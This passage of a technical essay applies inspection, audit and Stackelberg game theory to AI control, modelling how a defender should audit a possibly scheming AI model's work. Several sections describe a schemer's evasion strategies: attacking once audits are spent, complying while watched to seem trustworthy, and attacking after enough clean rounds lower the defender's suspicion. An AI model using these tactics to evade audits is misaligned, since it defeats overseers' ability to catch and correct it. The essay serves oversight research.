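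Imperfect audits widen the gap between the two approaches. If an audit finds an attack only 80 percent of the time, the audit rate needed to deter a model with *g* = 1 and *f* = 4 rises from 1/5 to 1/4. If it finds one less than 20 percent of the time, even auditing everything won't deter the model.

### A fixed number of audits

In Dresher's game, auditing doesn't reduce the defender's payoff, but the number of audits is limited. Suppose the model submits one piece of work in each of *n* rounds, and the defender can audit *k* of them. The model may attack at most once. It observes each audit when it happens, so it can track how many remain, but it must choose whether to attack in each round before learning whether the defender is auditing that round. The defender gets +1 if it catches the attack, −1 if it misses the attack and 0 if there is none. These are gains, so the defender now maximizes.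 The game is zero-sum and ends if the defender catches an attack.

Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the value with *n* rounds and *k* audits left and the attack still to come. Two cases are immediate. With no audits left, the model attacks safely, so *V*(*n*, 0) = −1. With an audit for every remaining round, it complies throughout, so *V*(*n*, *k*) = 0 when *k* ≥ *n*. In all other cases the current round is a small table whose entries include the values of shorter games:

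| | Model complies | Model attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender audits** | *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) | 1 |
| **Defender skips** | *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) | −1 |

Write *A* for the value after an audit of clean work and *C* for the value after a skipped audit of clean work. If the defender audits with probability *p*, it expects *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* when the model complies and 2*p* − 1 when it attacks. Setting these equal gives

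*p* = (1 + *C*)/(2 + *C* − *A*) and *V*(*n*, *k*) = 2*p* − 1 = (*A* + *C*)/(2 + *C* − *A*).

With two rounds and one audit, *A* = *V*(1, 0) = −1 and *C* = *V*(1, 1) = 0. The defender audits the first round with probability 1/3, and *V*(2, 1) = −1/3. With three rounds and one audit, *A* = *V*(2, 0) = −1 and *C* = *V*(2, 1) = −1/3. The defender audits the first round with probability (2/3)/(8/3) = 1/4, and *V*(3, 1) = −1/2.

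Using the audit carries no direct penalty, but it can still leave the defender worse off. If the defender audits clean work in the first of three rounds, the remaining game is worth −1, whereas saving the audit would have left a game worth −1/3. This difference of 2/3 has the same role as the loss of 1 from a wasted audit in the audit game.

The defender has one audit to use over three rounds. It plans the audit for the first round with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The third round is the most likely choice, even though the model never attacks there while an audit remains, because holding the audit until then keeps the model from waiting for a safe final round. The model gains from waiting only if it sees the defender use the audit early.

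The defender does worse when the model can see the audits. If it could not see them, the defender would choose each of the three rounds with probability 1/3, and the value would be 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 instead of −1/2. A modeler therefore has to decide whether the model in a control evaluation can observe which of its earlier work the defender checked.

von Stengel gives an explicit formula for a more general game. For Dresher's payoffs, it puts the value at minus the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose at most *k* items from *n*. With ten rounds, the value is about −0.82 for one audit, −0.64 for two and −0.20 for five. Nine audits bring it to −1/1023, so the tenth is worth almost nothing.

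*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, models a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector scores 1 for a catch, 0 for a miss and an amount between 0 and 1 if the smuggler never acts. Setting that amount to 1/2 gives Dresher's game on a different scale. The best probability of inspecting in the current round then equals the value of the game, which is the relation *V* = 2*p* − 1 rescaled.

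### Attacks that nobody noticed

The recursion implicitly assumes that after skipping an audit, the defender knows whether the model attacked. A real defender usually doesn't know this, but the assumption is harmless in Dresher's game. If the model has already used its one attack, nothing the defender does matters, so the defender can always act as though the attack were still to come.

The same reasoning doesn't obviously work for a model that may attack several times. Von Stengel studied this case with a series of thefts of nuclear material in mind, where the last theft may be worth the most because it completes a bomb. He proved that the inspector's best inspection probabilities depend only on the rounds and inspections left, not on how many violations the inspectee still intends or the reward for each. The defender can therefore use the same audit schedule without knowing how many attacks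 it has missed.

With three rounds, one audit and two intended attacks worth 1 each, the defender still audits the first round with probability 1/4. The model attacks in that round with probability 5/12, up from 1/4 when it had only one attack, and the value falls from −1/2 to −3/4.

The result requires the penalty for a caught violation to be a fixed multiple *b* of the reward the violation would have brought, and von Stengel proved that no other penalty rule works in a game of this form. For an AI model, the penalty for an exposed attack would have to be larger when the attack was more ambitious. If the defender responded to every exposed attack in the same way, such as by withdrawing the model, and the attacks had different rewards, the defender's best schedule would depend on attacks it couldn't see.

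Penalties work much the same way in the longer game as in a single round. In the zero-sum version, the inspector gains whatever the inspectee loses when caught. With three rounds and one possible attack, raising the penalty *b* from 1 to 4 lowers the probability of an attack in the first round from 1/4 to 1/7. It also shifts the audit toward the last round, with probabilities of 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7 across the three rounds. Von Stengel also solved a version in which a caught violation hurts both sides. In that version, each side's strategy depends on the other's payoffs. If catching a violation hurts the inspector half as much as missing one, the inspector's expected payoff in the three-round example is −0.8, regardless of the inspectee's penalty.

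### An auditor trained by rewards

Developers can set one kind of penalty directly, because they choose a model's training rewards. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an inspection game from two models in training. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to send it for a fuller check. The solver receives a reward *r*_A if its answer passes or goes unchecked and a lower reward *r*_M if the check finds misbehavior. It also gains an extra Ω from misbehaving, such as the approval that a persuasive wrong answer earns in ordinary training.

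In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability Ω/(*r*_A − *r*_M). This is *g*/(*g* + *f*) again, with *g* = Ω and *f* = *r*_A − *r*_M − Ω, since the solver keeps its extra gain even when the check exposes it. The rate of misbehavior depends only on the auditor's rewards. It equals the auditor's loss from a false alarm (checking a good answer) divided by the sum of that loss and the reward for a catch. A designer who controls both sets of rewards can therefore reduce misbehavior by raising the auditor's reward for catches.

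Agarwal and colleagues point out that training may not settle at this equilibrium. If the solver improves, checking no longer increases the auditor's expected reward, so the auditor stops, and misbehaving then increases the solver's expected reward again. They therefore had a controller score the results after each block of training and choose the next set of rewards from a list of eight. It gave the highest score to correct answers that the auditor left alone and the lowest to uncaught errors.

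They tested the method with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open language model for programming. The solver wrote Python code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or declined to object. On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts each, the share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Three comparison runs without the adaptive rewards ended between 59.8% and 62.2%.

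Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed on 86 percent of those it would have declined, compared with 58 percent overall, so it had learned to decline problems it was more likely to fail. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it submitted wrong code on 57 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for a solver trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it also solved fewer tasks. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

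In one comparison run with fixed default rewards, the auditor had too little reason to look, and by the middle of training it declined to object 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the tension in their theory, where a solver that looks safer weakens the incentive to monitor it. That can't be the whole explanation, because this solver still submitted wrong code in about 60 percent of attempts at the end of training. If the auditor rarely managed to write a test that exposed the bug, it would also have had little reason to try.

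They also propose a remedy in which a judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest, and neither model can see which answers are drawn. An auditor that never objects then can't hide the solver's errors, and the judge's findings can lower both models' rewards. Random review alone doesn't guarantee good behavior, because the penalty must also be large enough relative to the gain from misbehaving.

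Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" toward a behavior when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A penalty, in this sense, is an update that makes the behavior less likely. This definition assumes nothing about what the model wants, but such a penalty works only while audit results feed back into training. For a model deployed with fixed weights, a lower reward has no effect, and *f* has to come from what the model expects to lose. The experiment also concerned faulty code, not attacks by a model with a hidden aim. Such a model might comply during training to protect that aim, in which case the penalty would have changed its behavior but not its payoffs.

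### A fine that falls on the developer

The penalty can also fall on the company that runs the model. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied companies that must remove the influence of a person's data from a trained model on request, a process known as machine unlearning. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do less than it should. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and a regulator chooses how many tests to run. The regulator is more likely to detect inadequate removal if it runs more tests or if the company unlearns less thoroughly. A company that fails a test pays a fine and must redo the removal properly.

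In this game larger fines do improve compliance. The regulator counts the fine as revenue, so a higher fine gives it more reason to test, as in the laboratory version where the inspector benefits from catching a violation. The improvement shrinks as fines grow. In simulations calibrated on a small handwritten-digit classifier, compliance rose steeply at first and leveled off once the fine exceeded about twice the cost of a test. Lin and colleagues also found that when fines are high and there are many deletion requests, the regulator may do best to run fewer tests as requests increase, because the company responds to the extra requests by unlearning less thoroughly, which makes its violations easier to detect.

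The fine here is an ordinary penalty because a company has money to lose. The model that kept the data loses nothing and makes no choice in the game. If the model were scheming, a fine would affect its behavior only through the company's response, such as paying for more audits or retraining the model.

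## Who commits first, and what each side wants

In the inspection game, a harsher penalty did not help the defender, because the defender cut its audits as soon as the model behaved. A defender that can commit to an audit rate in advance avoids this problem. It can then deter attacks with few audits, but only if it knows what the model wants.

### Maximin, Nash and Stackelberg

A maximin strategy has the best worst-case outcome. Here that means the defender minimizes its maximum loss, but the name comes from games scored in gains, where a player maximizes its minimum gain. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) plays a best response to it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea for a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. In this section, the defender is the leader.

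In a finite zero-sum game, all three concepts give the same expected loss, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The adversary answers any announced strategy with the action that hurts the defender most, so the best strategy to announce is the maximin strategy, which is also the Nash strategy by the minimax theorem. In the audit game, the loss is 5/7 in all three cases, as long as the draws stay private.

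The previous section included a model that gains 1 from an unaudited attack and loses 4 from an audited one. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender audits 1/5 of the work and still loses 5/7, because the model attacks 1/14 of the time. If the defender instead commits to a rate just above 1/5, the model always complies, and the defender loses only about 1/5, all of it from auditing clean work.

The two audit rates are almost identical. Commitment matters because a committed defender keeps auditing even when it finds nothing. This is hard to sustain because every audit is wasted once the model complies, but if the model predicts that the defender will stop auditing, it has no reason to comply.

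| Approach | Audit rate | Loss if the assumed payoffs are right | Loss if the model attacks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 5/7 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/5 | 5/7 | 7.4 |
| Stackelberg commitment | just above 1/5 | about 1/5 | about 7.4 |

Being able to commit never hurts the leader in a two-player game like this one. von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash payoffs. The intuition, from Korzhyk and colleagues, is that the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy. In their small example, one of the leader's two actions gives it 1 less than the other whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader never uses it and gets a payoff of 1. If the leader commits to playing that action half the time, the follower is willing to switch to a response the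 leader prefers, and the leader gets 2.5.

The concepts also differ in what each side must know. A maximin defender needs to know only its own losses. A Stackelberg defender also needs to know the model's payoffs, but the model can respond to the announced audit rate without knowing the defender's payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, the model must know the defender's payoffs because it has to infer an audit rate it cannot observe. Korzhyk and colleagues consider it much harder to justify in practice the assumption that the model has this knowledge.

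### Ties and imperfect observation

At an audit rate of exactly 1/5, the model is indifferent between complying and attacking, but the defender loses 1/5 if it complies and 7.4 if it attacks. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks such ties in favor of the leader, here the defender, so the best rate is exactly 1/5. A weak one breaks them against the leader, and then no rate is best, because the defender can improve on any rate above 1/5 by moving closer to 1/5, but at 1/5 itself the model attacks.

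The defender can break the tie by auditing 20.1 percent of the work. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in almost all games, a leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff even when ties go against it. But the optimal commitment itself is usually fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if the leader's payoffs come from any continuous distribution, then with probability one its optimal commitment is unique and is either pure or unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

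This is because the leader's payoff is linear in the leader's probabilities as long as the follower's response stays the same. The leader can therefore keep improving by shifting those probabilities in some direction until its strategy is pure or the follower is about to switch responses. An optimal mixed commitment usually lies at a point where the follower is about to switch. Zero-sum games are an exception, because all of the follower's best responses cause the leader the same loss.

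A small margin protects against ties but not against a model that misjudges the audit rate. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) studied followers that see only a limited number of the leader's past actions. They showed that in most games that aren't zero-sum, an optimal mixed commitment loses its advantage if the follower is even slightly uncertain about what the leader is doing. They propose moving the commitment further into the region where the follower responds as the leader wants, by a margin that shrinks as the follower sees more actions.

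The audit game shows how big the margin may have to be. Suppose the model has watched the defender handle 25 pieces of work, takes the share audited as the audit rate, and attacks if it saw fewer than five audits. At a true rate of 1/5, the model sees fewer than five 42 percent of the time by chance, and the defender's expected loss is about 3.2. At a rate of 2/5, this happens only about 1 percent of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.44. That is still better than 5/7, but the defender has to audit twice as often to deter the model reliably.

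Whether audits deter the model depends on the audit rate it believes in, not the true rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes the same distinction for audits of people who game a classifier. If the auditor commits to an audit probability that the agent can observe, audits deter cheating once that probability times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. If audits are hidden, the agent's belief replaces the true probability. In a zero-sum game, a defender who plays the maximin audit rate doesn't need the model to know that rate. A model that misreads it may pick a worse response for itself, which can only help the defender.

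### How much to assume about the model's aims

A defender that assumes the game is zero-sum can ignore the model's aims, but it audits three and a half times as much work as it needs to if the model can be deterred. There is also little reason to expect real adversaries to want the exact opposite of what defenders want. In their discussion of terrorism, Korzhyk and colleagues cite Bier's observation that an attacker may care about an attack's propaganda value or the effort it takes, which may matter little to the defender.

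The case for modeling incentives goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal and colleagues apply this reasoning to trained models. The reasoning is most convincing in training, where the developer sets the rewards and so knows much of the payoffs.

For a deployed model with a hidden aim, the developer has to guess the model's payoffs, and overestimating how easily it can be deterred is the worse error. Let *π* be the probability that the developer makes this error and the model attacks anyway. An audit rate of about 1/5 then has an expected loss of 0.2 + 7.2*π*, which is below 5/7 only if *π* is less than 1/14. The developer would therefore have to be about 93 percent sure that this rate deters the model. Past behavior is weak evidence of that, because a scheming model benefits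 from seeming easier to deter than it is. Zero-sum payoffs are therefore the safer default for a control evaluation, which starts from the assumption that the model can't be trusted.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) takes a position in between, in which the leader plans for a follower that may choose any response close to its best one. In the audit game, if the model might attack whenever doing so leaves it at most *δ* worse off than its best response, the defender needs a rate just above (1 + *δ*)/5. As *δ* grows from 0 to 18/7, this rate rises from 1/5 to 5/7, and beyond that the defender should use the maximin rate. This approach may be too conservative, since it guards against near-best responses without modeling why the follower would choose them. The defender can vary *δ* to move between the two assumptions, but the theory gives no method for choosing its value.

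### Computing the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute an optimal commitment against one follower with known payoffs. The method solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the leader's best strategy among those that make the chosen action a best response, and the leader then takes the best of the results. The audit game needs two programs:

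- To make complying a best response, the audit rate *a* must be at least 1/5. The smallest loss is then 1/5.
- To make attacking a best response, *a* must be at most 1/5. The loss is 10 − 13*a*, so the smallest is 7.4.

The defender commits first. As in zero-sum games, the defender's best strategy can be computed efficiently when the payoff table is small enough to write out. The problem is much harder if the defender is unsure of the follower's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues report that with several possible types of follower, it is NP-hard and allows no good approximation guarantee unless P = NP.

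### Few audits, many targets

A defender usually has too few audits to check every piece of work. A security game models this by giving the defender limited resources to cover a set of targets and letting the attacker pick one to strike. Covering the target the attacker picks always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Suppose the model submits two pieces of code and one piece of text at once and can attack one of them. The defender has one audit.

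| | Code | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss from an unaudited attack | 28 | 4 |
| Defender's loss from a caught attack | −3 | −3 |
| Model's gain from an unaudited attack | 3 | 1 |
| Model's gain from a caught attack | −4 | −4 |

Deterring every attack would require auditing each of the two pieces of code with probability 3/7 and the text with probability 1/5. These add up to 37/35, slightly more than one audit, so the defender can't deter every attack. But it can choose which target the model attacks. If it audits each piece of code with probability 7/17 and the text with probability 3/17, all three attacks are equally good for the model. Moving a little probability from the text to the code makes the text the best target, and the defender loses about 2.8. If the model attacked code instead, the defender would lose about 15.2.

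If both sides instead choose at the same time, the defender uses the same probabilities, but in equilibrium the model attacks code about 31 percent of the time and the defender loses about 6.6. The two audit schedules match because, as Korzhyk and colleagues proved, the defender's optimal commitment in a security game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy whenever a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. Under that condition, a defender can use the same schedule without knowing whether the attacker can observe it.

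The theorem can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once, as an AI model that produces many pieces of work might. In experiments, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the two kinds of strategy differed in a relatively large share of such games.

A zero-sum defender would ignore the model's payoffs and split the audit evenly between the two pieces of code, which limits the loss to 12.5. If the assumed payoffs are right, the model attacks the text and this defender loses 4. A defender who models incentives loses 2.8 if the payoffs are right, but could lose up to 15.2 if they are wrong. With a fixed number of audits, the choice between the two assumptions makes less difference than it did for a single piece of work, because neither approach can use fewer audits.

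*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the defender choose the punishment as well. In its example, a hospital checks whether employees have looked at patient records without a good reason. Harsh punishment deters snooping but creates a fearful workplace, so severity lowers the hospital's payoff even if it catches nobody. Because the punishment multiplies the audit probability in the employee's payoff, the problem is no longer linear, and searching over punishment levels in small steps can take exponential time. Blocki and colleagues found an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in the number of targets and the digits of precision. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), adds several inspectors who may each lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets.

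Blocki and colleagues assume the audit rule is public because, as in cryptography, security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, which proposes security games for dividing scarce reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law. They call the assumption that the attacker observes the strategy a conservative design principle, since a policy that survives partial leaks is likely to do well in milder settings. Muthukumar and Sahai's result is a reason for caution about this argument, because when a policy works by deterrence, an attacker that sees too little of it can be more dangerous than one that sees all of it.

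Outside AI, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used security games to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used them to assign marshals to flights. Kim and colleagues say the games have saved the US government over $100 million. This record shows that the schedules are practical, but it is weaker evidence that attackers respond as the game model predicts. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that payoffs are difficult to estimate for AI, and their proposal focuses more on the people and institutions around an AI model than on the model as a strategic player.

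### Many agents that choose the worst equilibrium

A single follower who is indifferent between actions might choose the one the leader prefers. This is less plausible with many followers. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that the followers may all want to leave the equilibrium the leader likes best. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) therefore assume that the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal, the party that audits them.

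Their model describes a large population claiming benefits or credit. Each agent has a private type *i*, such as a level of need, and reports a type *k*, which may be false. A report of *k* brings a payment pay(*k*), and higher types receive more. The principal commits to auditing reports of *k* with probability *p*ₖ, at a price of *λ* per audit. An audit exposes any false report, and the agent then pays a penalty pen(*k*) that is at least as large as the payment. A false report of *k* is therefore worth

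pay(*k*) − *p*ₖ pen(*k*),

whatever the agent's true type, while the truth is worth pay(*i*).

This gives the equilibria a simple structure. Let *u* be the value of the most profitable lie. Agents whose honest payment exceeds *u* tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is below *u* all tell one of the lies worth *u*. The principal therefore only has to choose the threshold for honesty and the lie the remaining agents should tell. With *m* types there are about *m*² combinations, and Das and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy as close to optimal as desired in time proportional to *m*².

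An exact optimum may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, half the agents are low types, who are paid 1, and half are high types, who are paid 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the high type is 4. If a false claim is penalized with probability *p*, low types are indifferent between lying and honesty when 2 − 4*p* = 1, so *p* = 1/4. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the principal gets almost 15/8. At exactly 1/4, every low type lies in the worst equilibrium, and the principal gets only 1/4. The audit game has the same sudden drop at 1/5.

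Das and colleagues proved several further results:

- If the mix of types is unknown and changes every round, the principal can still learn which audits to use. Over *T* rounds, its total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows only in proportion to √*T*, so the average shortfall goes to zero.
- A higher penalty or a lower price per audit never leaves the principal worse off, since it can reduce its audits in proportion and keep the same behavior. This reverses the result for inspection games without commitment. In the audit game, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 lowers a committed defender's loss from about 1/5 to about 1/10.
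- Letting the audit rates depend on the reports that come in gives no advantage, provided that penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments.
- With a fixed audit budget in place of a price, an efficient algorithm finds an optimal policy that responds to the reports. If the budget is too small, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium under every policy, and the principal should spend all its audits on that claim.

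The best policy doesn't always stop every lie. In simulations where most agents were of the highest type, the principal did better by letting every agent claim to be that type than by running enough audits to deter the others from lying.

Copies of a scheming model would fit this framework only partly. Das and colleagues assume that each agent is self-interested and too small to affect the overall pattern of reports. Copies that share a hidden aim could sacrifice one to help the rest, and the theorems don't cover that case. Das and colleagues also assume that audits never miss a false report, and they list noisy verification as an open problem.

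### Safety and usefulness

The standard ways for a defender to handle a second objective are to add the objectives together with a weight, or to limit one and optimize the other. Das and colleagues use the first in their version with a price per audit and the second in their version with a budget.

The entries in the audit game's table combine two objectives, limiting harm and preserving useful work. Suppose a missed attack causes a harm of 10, a caught attack −4, and compliance 0, and each audit uses up 1 unit of useful work. Adding harm and lost work then gives the original table. At an audit rate of *a*, the defender loses *a* units of useful work on average, and the worst expected harm is 10 − 14*a* until *a* reaches 5/7, and 0 from there on.

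If the defender minimizes worst expected harm plus *w* times the lost work, the best audit rate is 5/7 for every *w* between 0 and 14, and zero above 14. The original game has *w* = 1. No weight makes a rate in between the unique best choice, so a small change in how much the defender values usefulness either leaves the audit rate unchanged or ends all audits. The defender can control the rate more easily by limiting worst expected harm. If the limit is 3, it audits half the work.

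The Pareto frontier is the set of rules that no other rule can beat on one objective without doing worse on the other. In the audit game, the frontier contains every rate from 0 to 5/7, and plotting harm against lost work for these rates gives a straight line. Minimizing a weighted sum of harm and lost work finds only the ends of a straight stretch, and it can miss rules altogether where the frontier bends inward.

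Randomizing between two rules can work better than using either one alone. Suppose the model submits one piece of code and one piece of text and attacks one of them, with the harms above. Always auditing the code allows a harm of 10 through the text, and always auditing the text allows a harm of 10 through the code. If the defender chooses between these rules by flipping a coin hidden from the model, the worst expected harm falls to 3 with no additional audits. If the model sees the coin, the worst expected harm returns to 10. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) derives the same limit for network monitoring.

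A defender that relies on deterrence but has a tight budget can do better by revealing part of its randomization. Suppose the defender faces the model with payoffs of 1 and −4 but can audit only about a tenth of the model's work. Auditing a tenth at random deters nothing, and the expected harm is 8.6 per piece. The defender could instead flip a coin for each piece and announce the result, auditing just over 1/5 of the pieces that come up heads and none of the others. The model then complies on heads and attacks on tails, which lowers the expected harm to about 5 per piece for almost the same number of audits. If the coin flips were secret, the harm would return to 8.6 because the model would respond only to the average audit rate.

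## Uncertainty about whether the model is scheming

The zero-sum audit game assumes that the model is scheming. A developer usually doesn't know whether this is true, and the model's behavior depends partly on how suspicious it thinks the developer is. The developer may then need to estimate the model's estimate of the developer's suspicion, and so on without end.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this regress with a lottery. Before play starts, chance draws each player's type, meaning everything private about that player. Each player learns only its own type, but all know the probabilities. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about the result of a chance move, which ordinary game theory can handle. Harsanyi also suggested imagining that each player is drawn from a mixed population of types.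 For an AI model, this could be the population of models that similar training runs would produce, some of them schemers.

Types can also represent uncertainty about abilities. Harsanyi modeled an action that a player cannot take as one whose payoff is so low that the player would never choose it. A defender unsure whether a model can carry out an attack can therefore add a type of model for which the attack has a payoff that low.

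### The best audit rate for a given prior

In the simplest version of the audit game with types, the model is scheming with probability *P* and honest otherwise. The honest type always complies. The scheming type plays the zero-sum game, so it chooses whatever hurts the defender most.

If the defender audits with probability *a*, it loses *a* on average against the honest type. Against the scheming type it loses the larger of *a* and 10 − 13*a*. At audit rates up to 5/7 the schemer does at least as well by attacking, and the defender's expected loss is

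(1 − *P*)*a* + *P*(10 − 13*a*) = 10*P* + (1 − 14*P*)*a*.

The best audit rate depends on the sign of 1 − 14*P*. If *P* is below 1/14, every audit raises the expected loss, so the defender never audits and expects to lose 10*P*. If *P* is above 1/14, more auditing lowers the expected loss until the rate reaches 5/7, where the expected loss is 5/7. Beyond that rate, the schemer complies, so further audits are wasted.

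The threshold equals the adversary's optimal attack rate in the original game because in both games the defender cares only about the overall share of work that contains an attack. When *P* is below 1/14, even a schemer that attacks every time cannot raise that share high enough to make audits worthwhile. When *P* is higher, the schemer attacks with probability 1/(14*P*), which keeps the share at exactly 1/14. Because the model might be honest, a schemer can attack about 36 percent of the time at *P* = 0.20, compared with 7 percent when the defender is certain that it is scheming.

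The schemer can calculate this attack rate only if it knows the defender's prior. Harsanyi's standard model assumes such shared knowledge, and *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes a controversy over how solutions built on it relate to subjective probability. The defender can avoid the problem by auditing at a rate of 5/7, which makes its average loss 5/7 whatever the AI model believes.

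Published estimates of *P* have mostly been well above the threshold. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gave a subjective probability of about 25 percent that using baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme would produce schemers. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, gave about the same figure for the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete. A forum post titled *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues for more optimism, partly because the first models plausibly capable of scheming gave reasons for reassurance that earlier theorists had not publicly predicted, though it acknowledges some evidence to the contrary. In the audit game, a change in *P* affects how often a developer should audit only if it crosses 1/14, so a developer who moves from 25 percent to 10 percent should keep auditing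 at the same rate.

### Designing for the prior or for the worst case

At *P* = 0.05, a Bayesian defender, who minimizes expected loss under its prior, never audits, while a worst-case defender ignores the prior and audits at a rate of 5/7.

| Audit rate | Loss if honest | Loss if scheming | Expected loss at *P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.65 |
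| 5/7 (worst case) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The Bayesian argument is that the worst-case defender sets its audit rate without considering how likely scheming is. It would audit 5/7 of the work even if the chance of scheming were one in a million. At *P* = 0.05, the audits find nothing 19 times in 20 and use up resources that could have gone to something else.

The worst-case design raises the expected loss by 0.21 per piece but lowers the loss from a schemer by 9.29. Overestimating the prior probability of scheming also does less harm than underestimating it, because auditing an honest model too much wastes far less than trusting a schemer can lose.

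The gap looks more serious over a whole deployment, because the model's type is drawn only once and applies to every piece of work. Over 1,000 pieces of work, the Bayesian design has an expected loss of 500 and the worst-case design one of about 714. But the Bayesian design has a 95 percent chance of losing nothing and a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000. A developer that could not survive a loss of 10,000 has good reason to prefer the worst-case design, even if it trusts its prior completely. A control evaluation measures only the loss from a scheming model, so its result for the Bayesian design would be a loss of 10 per piece of work.

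### What a clean record proves

A developer might hope to settle the question by watching the model for a while. If a schemer complies in each round with probability *c*, independently of earlier rounds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of scheming after *n* clean rounds as

*P* *c*ⁿ / (*P* *c*ⁿ + 1 − *P*).

With a prior of 0.20 and a schemer that complies in 90% of rounds, ten clean rounds lower the probability of scheming to about 0.08. That is still above 1/14, so the defender should keep auditing at a rate of 5/7. This calculation applies only if the defender knows that all ten rounds were clean. If it learns only from random audits at a rate of 5/7, ten rounds without a catch lower the probability to about 0.11. A schemer that suspects a test has an obvious reason to comply. If it always complies while the defender is watching, *c* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.20 however many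 clean rounds the defender sees.

The weak point is the assumed compliance rate, *c*. After twelve clean rounds, a defender that assumes *c* = 0.9 would put the probability of scheming at 0.066 and stop auditing. A schemer that knew this could comply for twelve rounds and attack in every round afterward. Bayes' rule is still correct, but the schemer chooses its compliance rate and may base that choice on what the defender will conclude from it.

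A Bayesian also cannot expect evidence to lower, on average, the probability that the model is scheming. As Renault (2018) puts it in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, the expectation of what I will know tomorrow is what I know today. In the example with *c* = 0.9, there is an 87 percent chance that all ten rounds are clean and the probability falls to 0.08, and a 13 percent chance that an attack raises it to 1. The average is 0.20, the same as the starting probability.

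### When the informed side should hide what it knows

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how a player should use private information when its actions give that information away. They developed the theory with Richard Stearns between 1965 and 1968, while researching arms control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1* collects the resulting papers.

In the basic repeated game with incomplete information, chance picks one of several payoff tables, and only the informed player learns which one. The two players then use that table in every round, and after each round both see the actions but not necessarily the payoffs. The game is zero-sum and is scored by the average payoff over a very large number of rounds. Here the informed player is the AI model, and the payoff is the defender's loss.

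Let *p* be the probability of the first of two tables. If the model ignored its information, the two sides would in effect be playing the average of the tables, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. The value of this average table is called the non-revealing value, *u*(*p*). Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the repeated game is cav *u*(*p*), the concave envelope of *u*, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph is the shape of a string stretched tight over the graph of *u*.

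In an audit version of one of Renault's examples, a model handles one piece of code and one piece of text in each round. Only one has a weakness that makes an attack harmful, and the model knows which. The model attacks one piece, and the defender audits one.

| | Defender audits text | Defender audits code |
|---|---|---|
| **Model attacks code** | 1 if the weakness is in the code, otherwise 0 | 0 |
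| **Model attacks text** | 0 | 1 if the weakness is in the text, otherwise 0 |

In a single round, the model should attack the weak piece. With even odds, it gets through half the time. But the defender learns from this choice which piece to audit from then on, so the model gains nothing in later rounds. If the model ignores what it knows, the average table has *p* and 1 − *p* on the diagonal, and *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). Because this function is concave, revealing information cannot raise the long-run average loss, and the model should hide what it knows. With even odds, it attacks each piece half the time and causes an average loss of 1/4.

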